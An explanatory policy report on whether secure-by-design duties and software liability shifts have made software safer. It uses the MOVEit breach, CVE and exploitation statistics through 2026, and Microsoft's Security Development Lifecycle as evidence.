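# Did secure-by-design mandates and liability shifts improve software security, and what does the record imply for AI developers?

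## What are secure-by-design duties and liability shifts, and why were they tried?

Secure by design means that software makers build security into a product's design and default settings instead of leaving it to the customer. Engineers have argued for this approach for decades, but governments have only recently sought to require it. Since about 2023, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have variously asked, paid and ordered makers to build safer products, and the EU has also rewritten its law on who is liable when insecure software causes harm.

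A design-stage duty is any outside obligation, voluntary or legal, on how a maker builds a product before it reaches users. A liability shift is a change in law that moves the cost of insecure software from users to the maker. A duty specifies in advance what the maker must do, whereas liability makes the maker pay afterwards and leaves it to work out how to avoid paying again. Policymakers have extended both ideas beyond ordinary software. In joint guidance from October 2023, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote that the same principles apply to companies that make AI systems.

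### The life of a vulnerability

MOVEit Transfer, made by the US company Progress Software, is a program that organisations use to send files to one another. In May 2023 a criminal gang called Clop used a vulnerability in the program (a flaw that lets an attacker make software do what it should not) to copy personal data from the systems of thousands of organisations.

The flaw was of a type called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a programmer writes a command such as "show the files of the customer called ..." and has the program fill the gap with whatever a visitor types on a web page. An attacker can type a name followed by another command, such as one to show everybody's files. The database receives a single string of text, with nothing to mark which words came from the visitor, and runs all of it. CISA and the FBI (2024), in *Malicious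 Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, blamed developers who fail to treat what users type as potentially malicious. Developers can prevent the attack for free by using a "prepared statement", in which the program fixes the command first and supplies the visitor's text separately, so that the database handles that text only as data. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements in 2004, and specialists have called SQL injection "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

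At this stage the flaw has harmed nobody. The programmer has saved a little time, the product works, and customers can't see a difference.

A well-meaning researcher who found the flaw would tell the maker, who could issue a patch before criminals learned of it. Criminals found the MOVEit flaw first, which made it a "zero-day". Progress Software (2026) said in a quarterly filing to investors that it discovered the attack on the evening of 28 May 2023. The company published an advisory on 31 May, according to Arete's *Observations on Progress Software's MOVEit Transfer Solution Vulnerability*. The flaw was given a number in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities (the CVE list). GCVE's *CVE-2023-34362*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, records that CISA added the flaw on 2 June to its list of vulnerabilities with evidence of use in real attacks, with a deadline of 23 June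 for fixing it.

A patch does nothing until customers install it, which they do "at their own expense", as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners put it. The patch also came too late for anyone Clop had already stolen from.

The financial effects since then have been uneven. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* put the gang's takings at up to $100 million. The flaw cost Progress $1.5 million in its 2023 financial year, on top of $3.7 million that insurers covered, while its revenue rose 15% to $694 million, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Organisations caught up in the breach have settled with the people whose data was stolen. Law360's *In re: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* lists $5.25 million from Cadence Bank, $2.4 million from a family-owned bank in Nebraska, and $2.5 million from Bank of America and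 the accountancy firm EY. Cadence Bank's settlement alone is more than three times what Progress, the software's maker, bore in 2023 after insurance. Nearly 200,000 people will share the $2.5 million from Bank of America and EY, or about $12.50 each before lawyers' fees.

That may change, because the litigation against Progress is still open. The Record counted about 144 class actions against the company, and 38 customers who wanted it to cover their losses. But three years after the attack, Progress Software reported net costs of $2.6 million for six months, on revenue of $501 million. No government had taken enforcement action, and the court had dismissed, in whole or in part, 23 of the test plaintiffs' 33 claims. The company's $15 million insurance policy had covered most of its costs, with about $1.1 million left. MOVEit was an unusually large breach, and many flaws never lead to one.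 Still, CISA and the FBI concluded more generally that customers, the economy and national security are "bearing the brunt of business decisions" to leave security out.

### The case for intervening, and the objection

The usual explanation for a maker leaving out a protection that has been available since 2004 is economic. A hospital choosing between two file-transfer programs can compare their prices and features, but it cannot inspect either one's code for badly built database commands. If it cannot tell which is safer, it will not pay more for the safer one, so a maker that spends money on security raises its costs without earning more. The British government acknowledged this "information asymmetry between vendors and buyers" in an assessment of its own cyber bill, according to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*.

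Better information would not be enough, though, because many of the people harmed by insecure software did not buy it. Someone whose bank used MOVEit did not choose the program and probably had not heard of it. The bank considered its own losses when it chose the program, but only some of its customers' losses, and the maker had even less reason to consider those customers. The Biden administration complained in its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that markets "impose inadequate costs on" and "often reward" companies that introduce vulnerable products.

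A business customer could in principle fix part of this with a contract that makes the maker pay for breaches. In practice, Government Technology's *What Is the National Cybersecurity Strategy?* explains, standard licence terms protect the vendor from claims even where the vendor is at fault for the flaw. The White House added that makers can use their market position "to fully disclaim liability by contract". These are separate faults in the market, and a remedy for one can leave the others in place. A security label helps the hospital compare products but does nothing for the bank's customers, and a ban on disclaimers does little for a buyer who cannot prove what went wrong.

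People who have worked on the problem in government tend to find this argument convincing. Martin quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to do so are too weak. Zabierek and Lord, who earlier led CISA's secure-by-design work, say in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026) that the industry's incentives "reward speed to market over customer safety".

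The standard objection is that software companies are themselves victims of criminals, as Progress was when Clop stole the data, and that users often leave patches uninstalled long after a maker has issued them. On this view, a government should focus on catching attackers and getting users to maintain their systems, not on punishing the companies. SC Media quoted Morgan Wright of the security company SentinelOne making a version of this argument about MOVEit after the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, closed its inquiry into Progress without taking action. Wright agreed with the outcome because nobody had known of the flaw and people who suffered could already sue. The Business Software Alliance, a trade body whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has also argued that liability would stifle innovation.

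Some of this is correct. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners conceded that secure-by-design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities", and they counted slow patching among the common causes of incidents. But faster patching could not have helped the victims Clop robbed before a patch existed. And although nobody outside the gang may have known of this particular flaw, the whole industry knew about this type of flaw and how to prevent it. The disagreement is about whether a maker should be held responsible for a flaw it did not know about but could have prevented. The thief's guilt does not settle that question, because several people can contribute to a harm and one of them may be able to prevent it far more cheaply than the rest.

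Jen Easterly, the former CISA director, liked to compare software with cars. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, she argued that the public blamed road deaths on bad driving until campaigners showed how much depended on the car's design, and that blaming users for not installing updates repeats the mistake. The comparison works well for default settings but less well for attackers, because they look for ways around each defense, and car safety involves no such opponent. If developers eliminate one type of flaw, attackers may turn to another, so fewer vulnerabilities might not mean fewer victims.

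Both camps have recently used AI's discovery of software flaws to support their case. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, warned in September 2026 that AI is exposing old, hidden flaws, and concluded that basic cyber hygiene has become critical (Starks, 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). Zabierek and Lord note that the flaws AI is finding are of the types that topped the lists twenty years ago, and conclude that software makers should have dealt with them.

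### Four kinds of duty

Governments that accept the economic argument have tried four kinds of duty, which differ mainly in who checks the maker's work and what consequences the maker faces for failure.

The mildest approach is the pledge, in which a software maker publicly promises to follow certain practices and reports on its own progress. Nobody outside the company has to check, and a maker that falls short risks some embarrassment. The main example is CISA's Secure by Design pledge of May 2024, which began with 68 companies and grew to more than 250.

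Under a purchasing condition, the government refuses to buy software unless the maker meets stated requirements. The maker often confirms this by self-attestation, a signed statement with no outside check. A maker that cannot sign may lose the sale, and one that signs falsely runs the more serious risk of a lawsuit. In 2023 the White House pointed to the False Claims Act, which lets the Justice Department sue contractors who knowingly misrepresent their security practices. The main weakness of a purchasing condition is that companies that sell nothing to the government can ignore it.

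Product law applies to everyone who sells in the market. Before sale, the maker must show that the product meets legal requirements. It does this through a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself or entrusts to an independent body. A regulator can investigate afterwards and impose fines. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the Act's main obligations start only in December 2027.

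With liability, a court does the checking, but only after harm has occurred and somebody has sued. A maker that loses pays damages, which have no obvious ceiling when a flaw has hurt millions of people. The claimant must show that the maker was careless under a negligence rule, but only that the product was defective and caused the harm under strict liability. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must adopt by December 2026, extends strict liability to software. Lawmakers can soften either rule with a safe harbour, which protects a maker that meets a stated standard.

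This order ranks the duties by how much a maker could lose, but a maker will also consider how likely the loss is. Progress, for example, has faced lawsuits since 2023 without a judgment against it. A modest fine from a regulator that inspects products every year might influence a company more than a small chance of a ruinous verdict.

### From Microsoft's turn in 2002 to the US reversal of 2026

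A company made the best-known early effort voluntarily. In January 2002, after internet worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told the company's staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. Such a change may not last without outside pressure. *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) describes a second overhaul at Microsoft that followed years of embarrassing hacks, and the company's leaders say this one is now producing results.

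Lawyers and economists debated software liability throughout those years, to little effect. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces the debate back several decades and credits the US strategy of March 2023 with reviving it. That strategy was the first real attempt by a US administration to put responsibility on software makers through national policy. In it, the White House wrote that responsibility must fall on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes" and "not on the end-users". It said companies needed freedom to innovate but should be "held liable when they fail to live up to the duty of care".

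The proposal was more cautious than those phrases suggest. It called for "reasonable precautions", a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability, and accepted that even the best security programmes miss some vulnerabilities. Volunteers would not be liable when their open-source components ended up in commercial products. Software makers that followed good practice would get a safe harbour, and those with market power could no longer disclaim all liability by contract. These changes needed an act of Congress, and Martin recounts that the effort stalled over how to define the standard of care. Without Congress, the administration could still publish guidance, launch the pledge and tighten its purchasing rules.

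The EU went further in 2024, when it adopted both the Cyber Resilience Act and the new product liability directive. The US then moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of June 2025 withdrew several of the requirements on federal suppliers, and on 6 March 2026 the Trump administration released a new cyber strategy. *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, counts three pages of substance, compared with roughly 34 in the 2023 strategy, and finds no discussion of new regulation or of greater liability for US companies. *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, also interprets the new strategy as a departure from the plan to shift liability towards developers.

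The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) contains almost nothing on software makers' responsibility. The nearest passage warns that "Cyber defense should not be reduced to a costly checklist", then promises to streamline regulation and "address liability". The administration did not specify whose liability it meant, or whether it would increase or reduce it. Relief for companies seems the likelier meaning, since the phrase sits between a promise to cut compliance burdens and one to align regulators with industry. Cybersecurity Dive noted that less regulation had been the business community's main request on cybersecurity. The strategy focuses mainly on attackers, whom the government will "detect, confront, and defeat". The 2023 strategy had aimed to relieve ordinary people of the burden of security, but the 2026 strategy says they "should take practical steps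 to protect themselves", though with the government's help.

Other governments have not followed the American change in policy. In October 2026 the British government promised a consultation on who should be liable for cyber breaches, after years of relying on voluntary codes.

All these measures rest on two claims, which their supporters usually make together. The first is that better design reduces vulnerabilities. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners relied on this claim when they wrote that a large set of vulnerabilities comes from "a relatively small subset of root causes", so that a maker who removes a cause removes every flaw it would have produced. The second is that an outside duty causes makers to design better. The White House asserted this in 2023, when it predicted that liability "will drive the market to produce safer products and services". The first claim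 could be true and the second false if makers respond to a duty with paperwork instead of better design, or if the makers who improve would have done so anyway.

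## How can one tell whether software has become more secure?

Testing either claim requires a measure of security, and people who argue about these duties often use different ones. A minister may cite the number of companies that signed a pledge, while an insurer may cite what it paid out last year. The evidence falls into five levels.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | What makers say they will do | Signatures on a pledge |
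| Practices | How makers build software | Share of database commands written as prepared statements |
| Flaws in products | Vulnerabilities in the software customers run | Share of programs in which a scanner finds a serious flaw |
| Exploitation | Vulnerabilities that criminals or spies use | New entries on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities |
| Losses | Harm to people and organisations | Stolen money, copied records, cancelled operations |

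Governments ultimately want to reduce losses, but promises are much easier to count. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, complained that many security metrics track inputs or outputs rather than results (*Is Defense Winning*, slides for the US Defense Department research centre CSIAC, 2025).

Improvement at one level does not always lead to improvement at the next. A software maker can sign a pledge without changing anything. It can train all its programmers and still sell a product full of code they wrote before the training. It can remove most of the flaws in a product without preventing a single attack, because attackers use very few flaws and need only one that works. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, since the MOVEit flaw added only one entry to CISA's list but Clop used it to steal data from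 thousands of organisations.

Losses can also fall without any improvement in software. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files and demand money, took 35% less in 2024 than in 2023. The analytics company Chainalysis attributed the drop to police action, international cooperation and victims' growing refusal to pay (cited in Healey and Jain, *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, 2025).

### Why raw CVE counts fail

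People most often quote the total number of new CVEs. In November, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total had reached six figures. The monthly figures in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set from the AI research group Epoch AI, add up to about 109,000 by 5 December, compared with about 47,800 in all of 2025. This increase does not show that software became more than twice as insecure in a year.

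A CVE is a record that somebody found a flaw, reported it, and got one of several hundred authorised organisations, typically software makers or security researchers, to give it a number. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* describes disputes over whether a report deserves an entry, and organisations that may lack the staff to handle everything they receive. So the number of CVEs can rise because programmers wrote more flaws, because more people looked for them, or because the organisations recorded them more thoroughly.

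Changes in record-keeping alone can greatly alter the number of CVEs issued. The Linux project gained the power to issue CVEs in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes that it had copied into older versions. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) reports that the advisory service of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, issued 4,313 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier. Much of the increase came from GitHub assigning CVEs to flaws it had already published under its own labels. Over the same period, Patchstack, which catalogues flaws in add-ons for WordPress websites, issued 43% fewer CVEs, which does not mean that WordPress became 43% safer.

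Even specialists have struggled to predict the total. In February 2026 FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published a median forecast of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, compared the first four months with a lower FIRST figure of 43,757 and found the total running 46% above it. But the four-month total of 20,293 was almost exactly on course for the median that SecureWorld reported, a third of which is about 19,800.

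In June, FIRST raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 CVEs, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The year's count passed that number in September. Gamblin's revised model predicted 5,784 CVEs for October, but the actual number was 17,001. If December matches November, the year's total will be about 123,000, above the top of FIRST's original range.

Better cataloguing explains much of the growth in the spring, but it can't explain the rise in June and July. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. Through Project Glasswing, the company let selected partners use the model to repair their own software, and OpenAI launched a similar programme in May. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI (2026) counted only CVEs of high or critical severity (a score of at least 7 out of 10) from 21 notable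 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. Before Anthropic's announcement, these organisations had never published more than about 490 in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. GitHub's advisory service is not among the 21, so its backlog of old advisories cannot have caused the increase.

The rise continued into the autumn. The monthly total across all issuing organisations and severities went from 9,756 in July to 17,001 in October and 17,223 in November. High and critical entries fell from 8,492 in October to 7,995 in November, but organisations also left more of November's entries without a score.

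Such a jump reveals little about the quality of new code, as individual makers' figures show. Microsoft's monthly update covered a record 206 flaws in June and then 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). In August it covered 418, one of which attackers were already using, according to Marinho's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (2026). Many of the flaws that AI tools find are old, so the rise between June and July doesn't mean that Windows became three times worse. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by such tools in a single version of its Firefox browser, and Atkinson, in *Security Stagflation*, describes one that had survived for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD, including all the years when the count was low. Fixing an old flaw raises the count even though it makes the product safer.

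A high count does not prove that products are getting safer either, because somebody still has to fix what the tools find. Atkinson points out that makers had patched fewer than 1% of the discovered vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's first report on Glasswing. Most of these discoveries are not in the catalogue. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) could match only 126 published CVEs to the 23,019 findings Anthropic had announced.

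Counting only serious flaws, as Epoch AI did, removes some of the noise, but the count then depends on who rates severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores to CVE entries. NIST used to aim to analyse every entry and score it, even if the issuing organisation had already done so. It abandoned that aim on 15 April 2026, explaining that submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025 and that its staff were falling behind despite analysing a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025 (NIST, 2026). The database still lists every CVE, but according to Atkinson, NIST now prioritises three groups: flaws on CISA's exploited list, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that an earlier executive order defines as critical. NIST no longer routinely adds a second severity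 score, and it has set aside most of its backlog from before March.

NIST's change makes it harder to compare one year with another. The only score available is now often the one chosen by the organisation that issued the CVE, which may be the maker of the product. A maker that wants to appear more secure has some freedom to rate its own flaws as less serious, and NIST is now less likely to publish a different score. NIST also made the change eight days after Anthropic's announcement, so any series built on its scores has a break in method at almost the same time as the jump in discovery. Epoch AI's figures are less affected because they already used the issuing organisation's score where there was one.

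### Counting the flaws that attackers use

Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities avoid part of the problem, since an old flaw isn't added merely because an AI tool found it. Garrity counted 495 vulnerabilities added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVEs grew 45% over the same period. Additions to the list equaled 1.4% of new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

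This fall is easy to misread. Garrity's growth rates and Epoch AI's monthly totals give approximate figures for the two half-years:

- Second half of 2025: 450 exploited ÷ 24,200 CVEs = 1.9%
- First half of 2026: 495 exploited ÷ 34,900 CVEs = 1.4%

The share of CVEs that attackers used fell by about a quarter, from 1.45% to 1.10%. But attackers used about 45 more flaws than before, and the share fell only because the total number of CVEs grew faster. It would have fallen by exactly as much if all of the 10,700 extra CVEs had been old flaws that researchers found in products their makers had not touched, even though no product would have improved.

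The ratio also counts exploited flaws that are not among the CVEs it divides by. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's report, gives the age of each flaw when evidence of its exploitation appeared. Of the 495 flaws, 148 had been in the catalogue for more than a year, so they are not among the CVEs of the latest six months, which the ratio uses as its denominator.

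Garrity also found that the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may well be getting faster, but the median would also fall if they exploited fewer very old flaws and took just as long to exploit new ones. Other figures in the report give little sign that attackers are getting faster in general. They exploited about 200 of the half-year's new CVEs within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), and the share they exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

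Garrity concluded that people had overhyped the danger from AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws he could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. FIRST made a similar argument in June, when it found that the number of flaws with confirmed or probable exploitation had stayed largely flat while the total number of flaws rose. These findings came early, however, and CyberScoop pointed out that none of the major AI bug-hunting programmes had been running for the whole half-year.

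A later count is less reassuring. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story about findings by Google Threat Intelligence Group, reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities for January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds, whereas VulnCheck's list grew by a tenth. The group's own report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concluded at the end of September that AI was measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are both discovered and exploited. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more had joined within a week. Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to work out from patches how to exploit the same flaws in systems that have not yet been patched.

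The two lists cover somewhat different periods, and each organisation can record only the attacks that somebody noticed. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as bait and observed attacks on them using 61 of the 495 flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. A third of the 495 were in systems for managing websites, mostly WordPress add-ons, and several specialist companies watch WordPress closely. A product that no such companies watch might have a better record only because attacks on it go unnoticed.

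### From fewer flaws to fewer losses

Healey and Jain propose national indicators that would connect the evidence on flaws with the evidence on harm. They sort the indicators into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and state in advance what one would expect to see if defenders were gaining on attackers. If software were becoming more secure, for example, its flaws would be less severe and harder to exploit, no single type of flaw would dominate, and critical infrastructure would contain less abandoned code. If attackers were struggling, they would have to switch from stolen passwords to harder methods.

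Stating the expectation first is useful because many security figures can support opposite conclusions. Google observed 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. Attackers might have become more skilled, or customers might have patched known flaws so quickly that attackers needed new ones. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which Atkinson cites, found that exploiting a vulnerability had for the first time become the most common way into an organisation. That could reflect worse software or better protection against stolen passwords.

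Healey and Jain gathered the available data in 2025 and found that products had improved. Veracode, a company that scans software for flaws, reported that the share of applications free of the ten most critical types of web flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025. Cobalt, which tests customers' systems by attacking them, found that serious flaws fell from 20% to 11% of its findings. Both companies see only the software of organisations that pay for security testing, so the average product is probably less secure. Still, the two companies use different methods and both found improvement.

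Healey and Jain cite the research firm Cyentia, which found that losses had nonetheless grown. The median loss from an incident was 15 times higher than in 2008, and nearly eight times higher relative to a company's revenue. A typical company was 3.7 times as likely to have an incident. The largest companies had become a third less likely to have one, while small businesses had become twice as likely. Of the indicators of harm that Healey and Jain could find, only insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents were clearly falling, and nobody seemed to have solid figures on deaths.

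Losses might have grown even faster if software had not improved, because companies now depend on it for far more than they did in 2008. But a drop in the number of flaws would not prove that a government had kept a promise to reduce the number of victims.

### What a causal test needs

Even if losses fell, that would not show that a design-stage duty had caused the fall. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recommends that policymakers establish a baseline for each indicator, predict how it should change if their policy works, and track it. This is a sensible way to catch a failing policy, but showing that a policy works also requires a comparison group and a change with a clear date.

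The baseline has to cover several years to show the existing trend. Most of the improvement that Veracode measured came after 2020, but it may have been under way before the White House published its strategy in March 2023. Someone who compared only 2022 with 2025 might give the strategy credit for all of it. A simple before-and-after comparison of CVE counts would instead make the strategy appear to have done harm, because their growth had already sped up in October 2022, according to Empirical Security.

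A comparison group helps separate the effect of a duty from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Suppose a purchasing rule takes effect on a known date, and independent testers examine products with the same tools before and after. Serious flaws per million lines of code fall from 10 to 7 in products from makers that sell to the government, and from 10 to 8 in products from makers that do not. The second group improved by 2 without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is a reduction of 1 flaw per million lines, not 3.

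This calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the rule, which is often doubtful. Companies that sign a pledge may be the ones that were already planning to improve. A product law applies to every maker in the market, so the comparison group must come from another country. But many makers sell the same product everywhere. If a European law led them to fix it, American customers would benefit too, and a comparison of the two markets would show no effect.

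Timing also makes a law's effect hard to measure. Makers may start work when a legislature passes the law, years before it applies, and customers may keep running older versions long afterwards. If a duty took effect in 2026, its effect on CVE counts is hard to separate from that of the new AI tools arriving around then. A comparison group would help only if its makers had used those tools about as much as the makers under the duty.

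Measures of losses depend more than measures of flaws on things other than the software's security. If attackers move from banks to schools, the banks' suppliers will appear to have improved. Arrests and sanctions can reduce attacks even when products are no more secure. Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility*, argued that the United States needs metrics that separate the effects of deterring attackers from those of making the internet easier to defend. Losses also depend on how quickly customers patch, which can get worse while products get better. The Verizon figures that Atkinson cites show that the time organisations take to fully fix a vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43.

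Counting flaws in products is therefore the best way to detect the effect of a design-stage duty, but the count must be adjusted for growth in the amount of code. If a maker doubles the size of its product, the total number of flaws will rise even if the new code has half as many flaws per line as the old. Vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities found per million lines of code, makes this adjustment, and Google has used it to track its Android phone software. It does not adjust for how hard people search, so a comparison across 2026 would also need testers who used the same tools throughout.

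## Do secure development processes reduce vulnerabilities?

A secure development process adds security steps to a software maker's ordinary engineering work, so that security does not depend on individual programmers remembering it. The best known is Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which grew out of Bill Gates's instruction to staff in 2002. No law required Microsoft to adopt the SDL, so its record is evidence about whether better design reduces vulnerabilities, but provides little evidence about whether outside requirements lead to better design.

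### What the process requires

Lipner and Howard, who worked at Microsoft, described the process in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) while the company was making it mandatory for most of its software. A file-transfer program like MOVEit shows how the steps work together.

At the planning stage, a central security team assigns the product an adviser, who stays with it until release. The engineers then write a threat model, which lists what each component must protect, how an outsider can reach it, what an attacker could do and how likely that is. For the file-transfer program, the list would include customers' files, the web page where visitors type, and the risk that someone types a database command there. The engineers choose a countermeasure for each threat, in this case prepared statements. They also try to shrink the "attack surface", which is everything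 in the program that an attacker can reach. They leave features that few customers need off by default and run the rest with as few privileges as possible.

Coding rules would then forbid programmers from building database commands out of visitors' text. Static analysis tools search the code for known kinds of mistake without running it, and colleagues read the code to catch mistakes the tools miss. Fuzzing tools feed the program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it fails. When the program is complete, the team holds a "security push", another round of review and testing that also covers code from earlier versions.

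Between two and six months before the software is finished, the central team carries out a final review, which for a major product includes trying to break in. If the reviewers find several unsafe database commands, the developers are supposed to fix them and work out why the earlier steps missed them. After release, the maker likewise patches each reported flaw, looks for the same mistake elsewhere and, where possible, updates its scanning tools to catch it.

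### Microsoft's before-and-after figures

Windows Server 2003 was the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of these steps. The company compared it with its predecessor, Windows 2000, at least three times:

- In the first 320 days, Microsoft issued 9 serious security bulletins (notices of patches) for the new system, against 40 for the old one, or 78% fewer.
- In the first year, Microsoft counted 63% fewer serious vulnerabilities.
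- In the first two and a half years, Microsoft (2005) counted 49 vulnerabilities against 84, or 42% fewer.

The advantage seems to shrink over time, although the three counts measure different things and one bulletin can cover several flaws. An early count may understate the flaws in any new product, because researchers need time to learn how it works.

Lipner and Howard concluded that the SDL was effective, although they wrote in the same paper that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims. Their caution was better founded than their conclusion, because Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 came out three years apart and differed in much more than how Microsoft built them. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so its own staff rated that system's flaws afterwards. The 2002 security push also began when Windows Server 2003 was nearly complete, so the figures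 partly measure a one-off emergency effort.

Microsoft repeated the exercise with Windows Vista. It fixed 36 flaws in Vista's first year, compared with 65 in the first year of its predecessor, XP, according to SC Magazine's *microsoft vista safer in first year than other operating systems*. IT Business reported that 30 flaws in Vista and 54 in XP were still unpatched at the end of their first years, which suggests that Microsoft wasn't simply fixing flaws more slowly. Both counts were about 45% lower for Vista.

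Dave Marcus of the security company McAfee made the stronger criticism, telling SC Magazine that he knew of no business running Vista. If few people used it, attackers had little reason to study it. In Computerworld's *microsoft vista most secure windows*, John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner also questioned the value of counting bugs but still called Vista a major security improvement over XP.

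The nearest thing to a comparison group comes from David Litchfield, a researcher at NGS Software, who compared Microsoft's database product with Oracle's. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) recounts that he credited the SDL for the low number of flaws in Microsoft's product since 2002. He thought Oracle had no such process and kept "making the same basic mistakes". The comparison covers only one pair of products, and Litchfield had to infer Oracle's methods from its patches.

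Microsoft's software probably became more secure between 2002 and 2004. Its security bulletins for all products fell from 72 to 45 over that period, according to *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005). How much of the improvement the SDL caused is unknown.

### Did the improvement last?

*Two decades of secure software development*, a review by Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University, found that secure development methods had changed surprisingly little since the early 2000s, and that the common types of flaw had changed little too. Errors in handling memory made up about 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities throughout 2006 to 2018, despite what Poll called "huge investments" in training, coding guidelines and tools.

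Poll took this as a sign that such measures offer only limited protection against memory errors. But the figure is a share of all flaws, which can stay the same while the total falls. If Microsoft had 100 flaws, 70 of them in memory handling, and the SDL halved every type, 35 of the remaining 50 would be in memory handling, which is still 70%. So the figure shows that Microsoft got no better at preventing memory errors relative to other flaws, but it doesn't show that the SDL failed.

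Microsoft's later breaches are harder to dismiss. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. By then, Russian hackers had also gained access to the email of Microsoft's own executives through an old test account that lacked a second login check.

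Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security over any conflicting priority, much as Gates had done in 2002. This time the company also tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals.

A coding error helped the Chinese hackers, but both attacks depended mainly on how Microsoft managed keys and accounts in its cloud services. The SDL of 2005 was largely a process for writing software that customers would run themselves. A company can keep following such a process while its business moves into areas the process doesn't cover.

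The process misses many flaws even within its intended scope. Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 flaws that had all gotten past whatever checks the company ran before releasing the software. Nobody knows how many flaws there would have been without those checks.

### Evidence from other makers

Other organisations eagerly copied the idea but did little to test it. In *Secure Software Development Methodologies*, Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya (2022) examined 28 such processes, 14 from industry, six from governments and eight from academics. They concluded that none of the industry or government documents gave evidence that the processes worked. That includes NIST's framework, the source of the practices in the US government's attestation form for suppliers. NIST argued that its practices would reduce vulnerabilities but gave no experimental results.

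The academic evidence is also thin. In the most striking result, an accounting system had 129 security breaches in three years, about 43 a year, and none in the year after its developers adopted a secure process. But this was a single system, and Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya could not tell what process, if any, the company had followed before. Two other case studies covered only the requirements and design stages, and four of the eight academic proposals came with no evidence.

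It is also hard to tell who has adopted a given process. *Have heard of it*, which surveyed 37 practitioners and interviewed eight, found that organisations mostly use frameworks they made themselves. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 specialists at 12 companies in Germany. The specialists complained most often about the complexity of security, followed by constant change and high costs. One manager said that customers never refuse security outright but often give new features a higher priority. A software maker under those pressures could claim to follow a process while skipping its expensive parts.

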